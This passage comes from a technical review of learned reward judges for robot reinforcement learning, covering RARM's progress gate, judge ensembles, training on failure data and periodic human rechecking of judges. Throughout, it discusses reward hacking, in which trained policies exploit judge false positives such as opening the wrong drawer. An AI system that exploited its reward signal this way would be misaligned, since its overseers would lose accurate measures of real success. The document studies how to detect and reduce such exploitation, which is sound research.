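where $g$ is the similarity score. The first term measures how well the demonstration matches itself at that point. The threshold therefore varies from clip to clip, which is useful because distinctive movements attract higher scores than slow, uneventful ones.

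The robot receives a reward of 1 when a confident match lies further along the demonstration than any earlier one, and 0 otherwise. Holding a pose that makes the task look nearly finished therefore earns a reward at most once. However, recorded progress never falls, so a false match near the end of the demonstration removes the rewards for all the steps the robot has yet to perform.

Yang and colleagues used RARM with DSRL to steer the policy $\pi_0$ on a real two-armed robot. The table gives the number of successes in 30 test attempts before training and after 90 training attempts with each reward.

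| Task | Before training | Success-only reward | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Hand over container | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold shirt | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

Across the four tasks, policies trained with RARM succeeded in 85% of attempts, compared with 53% for the success-only reward and 45% for Robometer. On the hand-over task, Robometer's progress scores led to a worse policy than the success-only reward did, so giving unreliable partial credit can be worse than giving none.

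These policy results support RARM, but they do not show how much the gate contributed, because RARM also had a demonstration of each task, while Robometer works from an instruction. The gate's effect is clearer in two simulated tasks, where policies did worse without it. They also did worse when the gate was so strict that it rarely registered progress.

The team also compared one failed and one successful attempt at folding cloth. The failure earned half as much reward as the success with the gate, and 1.89 times as much without it. With Robometer and the same reward rule, the failure earned 0.88 times as much as the success. The gate's effect is large, but it comes from a single pair of attempts.

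The experiments were not a strict test of reward hacking because, in simulation, the policy also received 5 points for true success and lost 0.5 points per step. This correct signal could counteract RARM's errors.

A gate also cannot stop an error that produces a confident match. In one simulated task, RARM worked about as well when the demonstration showed an object with a different colour, shape and texture. This tolerance makes demonstrations easier to reuse, but it could also lead RARM to match a robot opening the upper drawer to a demonstration of opening the middle one. RARM receives no instruction that could distinguish the two. A test with a second drawer in the scene would show how serious this problem is.

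### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the scores of several judges. Suppose the errors of $K$ judges each have variance $\sigma^2$ and any two judges' errors have correlation $\rho$. The error of their average score then has variance

$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\Big).$$

Averaging five judges reduces the error variance to 20% of a single judge's if their errors are independent, but only to 60% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, adding more judges can never bring the variance below 50%.

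Combining judges' verdicts can't remove errors that all the judges share. Suppose three judges each accept 10% of failures, and the policy earns a reward only if all three accept. If their errors are independent, only 0.1% of failures pass. But if all three wrongly accept the same 4% of failures, perhaps because the arm hides the drawer, those failures will always pass, and training will make them more common. Requiring agreement also rejects more successes. If each judge independently recognises 90% of successes, all three recognise only 73%.

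On the first drawer layout, averaging Robometer's and RoboReward 8B's scores for the untrained policy's rollouts gives wrong-object failures a mean of 0.78, compared with 0.56 for all rollouts. Each judge overrates these failures, so any weighted average of the two does too, and the check before training would still flag the reward.

A more cautious ensemble uses the lowest score or subtracts a penalty when the judges disagree. This helps only if at least one judge gives the failure a low score, which is more likely if that judge was trained on different evidence. The small verifier that Luo and colleagues trained on simulator labels scored wrong-object failures below the average rollout, and training a policy on its scores raised success without increasing those failures. That result shows the value of a judge with different errors, but it isn't a test of an ensemble of general-purpose judges.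 The case for such ensembles is still mostly theoretical, with no direct support from tests of human agreement, policy performance or reward hacking.

### Training on failures

Tian and colleagues argue that reliable judges need recordings of failed, clumsy and even dangerous behaviour. Robot datasets contain few such recordings, because they are expensive to produce and developers of imitation learning usually discard them. The team tested three judges, ReWiND, GVL and Robo-Dopamine, on real attempts from RoboArena. The judges put 72% to 77% of pairs in the same order as the human evaluators on pick-and-place tasks, but only 52% to 62% on tool use. Guessing would give 50%.

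The team then gave GVL examples of failures in its prompt. Written descriptions alone hardly helped. Adding videos of the failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, where mistakes such as a missed grasp are easy to see. Accuracy on pouring and tool use improved by about 10% when the examples also included a reward for each moment.

The team had GVL score each pair of attempts ten times and kept the scores that ranked the pair as the human evaluator had. GVL improved when given these scores as examples, even though nobody had labelled the rewards directly.

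This experiment supports using failure data, as measured by agreement with people. However, the failure descriptions came from evaluators' comments on the test tasks, so the gains may be smaller for unfamiliar failures. Removing simulated failures from SOLE-R1's training data led to more reward hacking, which adds independent support. Evidence from policy performance is harder to interpret, because people supplied the success signal when *The Right Kind of Wrong* trained policies with judges adapted to four sources of failures.

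The main objection is that old failures do not cover those that a new policy will find. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) points out that a fixed set of negative examples stops a policy from exploiting the judge only if it covers every state the robot might reach. For example, a judge trained on a thousand attempts in which the robot missed the drawer handle may still accept an attempt that opens the wrong drawer. Liang and colleagues, who trained Robometer on many failures, also warn that exploration during reinforcement learning produces failures unlike those in the training data.

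Tian and colleagues discuss a version of this objection, that developers should estimate the judge's uncertainty instead of trying to collect every failure. They reply that a false-positive rate is measured on failures, so successes alone are a poor basis for calibrating it. This is a good argument for collecting some failures, but it does not show that past failures are enough. RARM's gate needs no failures and still reduced false rewards in the cloth example, which complicates the reply a little, although measuring that reduction did require failures.

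More failure data may also reduce one type of error but not another. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* describes VLAC-Cut, a judge trained on failures, setbacks and recoveries. It was the best specialised single-camera judge at detecting when progress fell, but it detected few of the moments when a robot undid an earlier achievement. The survey recommends labelling failures by cause, such as a drop or a wrong destination, and measuring detection separately for each.

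### Rechecking the judge

The most relevant failures are those that the current policy produces and the judge scores highly. A developer can find them by pausing policy training at intervals and having a person label the highest-scoring recent rollouts, then retrain the judge on its mistakes. Instruction rewriting, as in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, happens before policy training, so it cannot use these failures.

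Singh and colleagues rechecked their judge in this way on real robots. The judge was a classifier that started from images of successful outcomes. At fixed intervals, the system selected the image with the highest predicted probability of success since the last check. A person labelled it as a success or failure, and the team fine-tuned the classifier with the new label. Each training run collected tens of thousands of images, of which a person labelled only 25 to 75. Selecting the images about which the classifier was most uncertain worked less well. The labels were meant to remove false positives, and a policy trained to maximise reward moves towards outcomes with the highest predicted probability of success.

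Downstream performance supports the method, since robots trained this way learned to drape cloth, put books on a shelf and push mugs onto a coaster within one to four hours. The full method also built on VICE, an earlier technique that needs no further labels, so the labels were not the only protection against false positives. *SERL* (2024) explains that VICE adds every state the policy visits to the classifier's training data as a failure and updates the classifier after each round. A state wrongly classified as a success therefore stops earning reward soon after the policy discovers it.

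VICE also mislabels real successes as failures. Suppose half of the training examples are the original successes and half come from the policy, which succeeds in a share $s$ of its examples. If its successes look like the originals, the best possible classifier gives them a probability of

$$\frac{1}{1+s}.$$

The judge's score for a success is 1 if the policy never succeeds and 0.5 if it always does. Successes still score above failures, but a fixed threshold of 0.8 would reject all of them once the policy succeeded more than 25% of the time. A success that looked unlike any of the original images would appear in the training data only as a failure.

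Later projects vary in how much they recheck the judge. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) collected extra examples of false positives and missed successes for some tasks to improve its reward classifier. *Large Reward Models* (2026) kept the judge frozen throughout reinforcement learning, and *VLAW* tuned its judge only in the first of two rounds.

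A fixed judge can be good enough for a short training process. *CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) calibrated a judge once, on 100 human comparisons that included attempts by the initial policy. It then used the judge for two cycles of 100 rollouts per task on a humanoid robot, and success rose to nearly 100%. Each cycle retrained the policy by imitation on the original demonstrations and the scored rollouts, which probably gave the policy less opportunity to exploit the judge's errors than a long reinforcement-learning run would.

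### How many rollouts to label

If a share $q$ of the rollouts in a sample are exploits, the chance that $n$ random labels include at least one is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

Suppose 1% of all rollouts since the last check exploit the judge. A random sample would need 299 labels for a 95% chance of finding one. If all the exploits are among the highest-scoring tenth, they make up 10% of that group, and 29 labels randomly drawn from it give the same chance. In the extreme case of the second drawer layout, any four of Robometer's 16 highest-scoring rollouts would have included a wrong-object failure.

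The interval between checks matters because exploits spread. In the earlier example, an exploit starts in one of every 1,000 attempts and its odds double with each round of training. After five rounds, it occurs in about 3% of attempts and makes up about 31% of the highest-scoring tenth. Labelling nine attempts from that tenth would be enough for a 95% chance of finding it. After another five rounds, the policy would have much more to unlearn.

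A separate random sample of rollouts is needed to estimate how often the policy succeeds and to find successes that the judge missed. The highest-scoring rollouts do not show the success rate, and they contain few of the missed successes. The drawer policies trained for 40 rounds of 126 attempts. Labelling 30 high-scoring and 30 random rollouts every five rounds would take 480 labels, or about 10% of the 5,040 attempts, but 30 random rollouts give only a rough success rate at each check.

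### New errors after an update

Retraining a judge on a few mistakes can cause new ones. Suppose the upper drawer is open in all the newly labelled false positives. The judge may learn that an open upper drawer means failure, although that drawer was partly open at the start of every attempt. It would then reject successes too. Including successes from the same scenes in the new training data makes an open drawer a less reliable sign of failure.

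There is little direct evidence of this effect during robot training, but related results make it plausible. Training on robot data improved RoboReward overall but made it worse on the coffee-making dataset. Rewriting the judge's instructions removed its false positives on the can task but made it miss more successes.

A developer can look for new errors by keeping a fixed set of labelled rollouts from earlier checks and rescoring it after each update to the judge. The developer should also keep some of the latest labels out of the retraining data, since a judge will usually perform well on mistakes it has just learned from. If reinforcement learning reuses old attempts, their rewards need updating too. Singh and colleagues' algorithm recalculates the reward each time it draws an old attempt from memory.

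Updating the judge also changes what its scores mean. If perceived success falls from 70% to 50% after an update, the policy may be no worse, because the new judge may reject more failures. Scoring the same rollouts with both versions shows how much of the drop comes from the judge. Reward hacking also has to be tested again, because a test on the original frozen judge doesn't show what happens when the judge is updated during training. The new test has to cover the whole procedure, including the human labels and the updates, and measure true success independently throughout.
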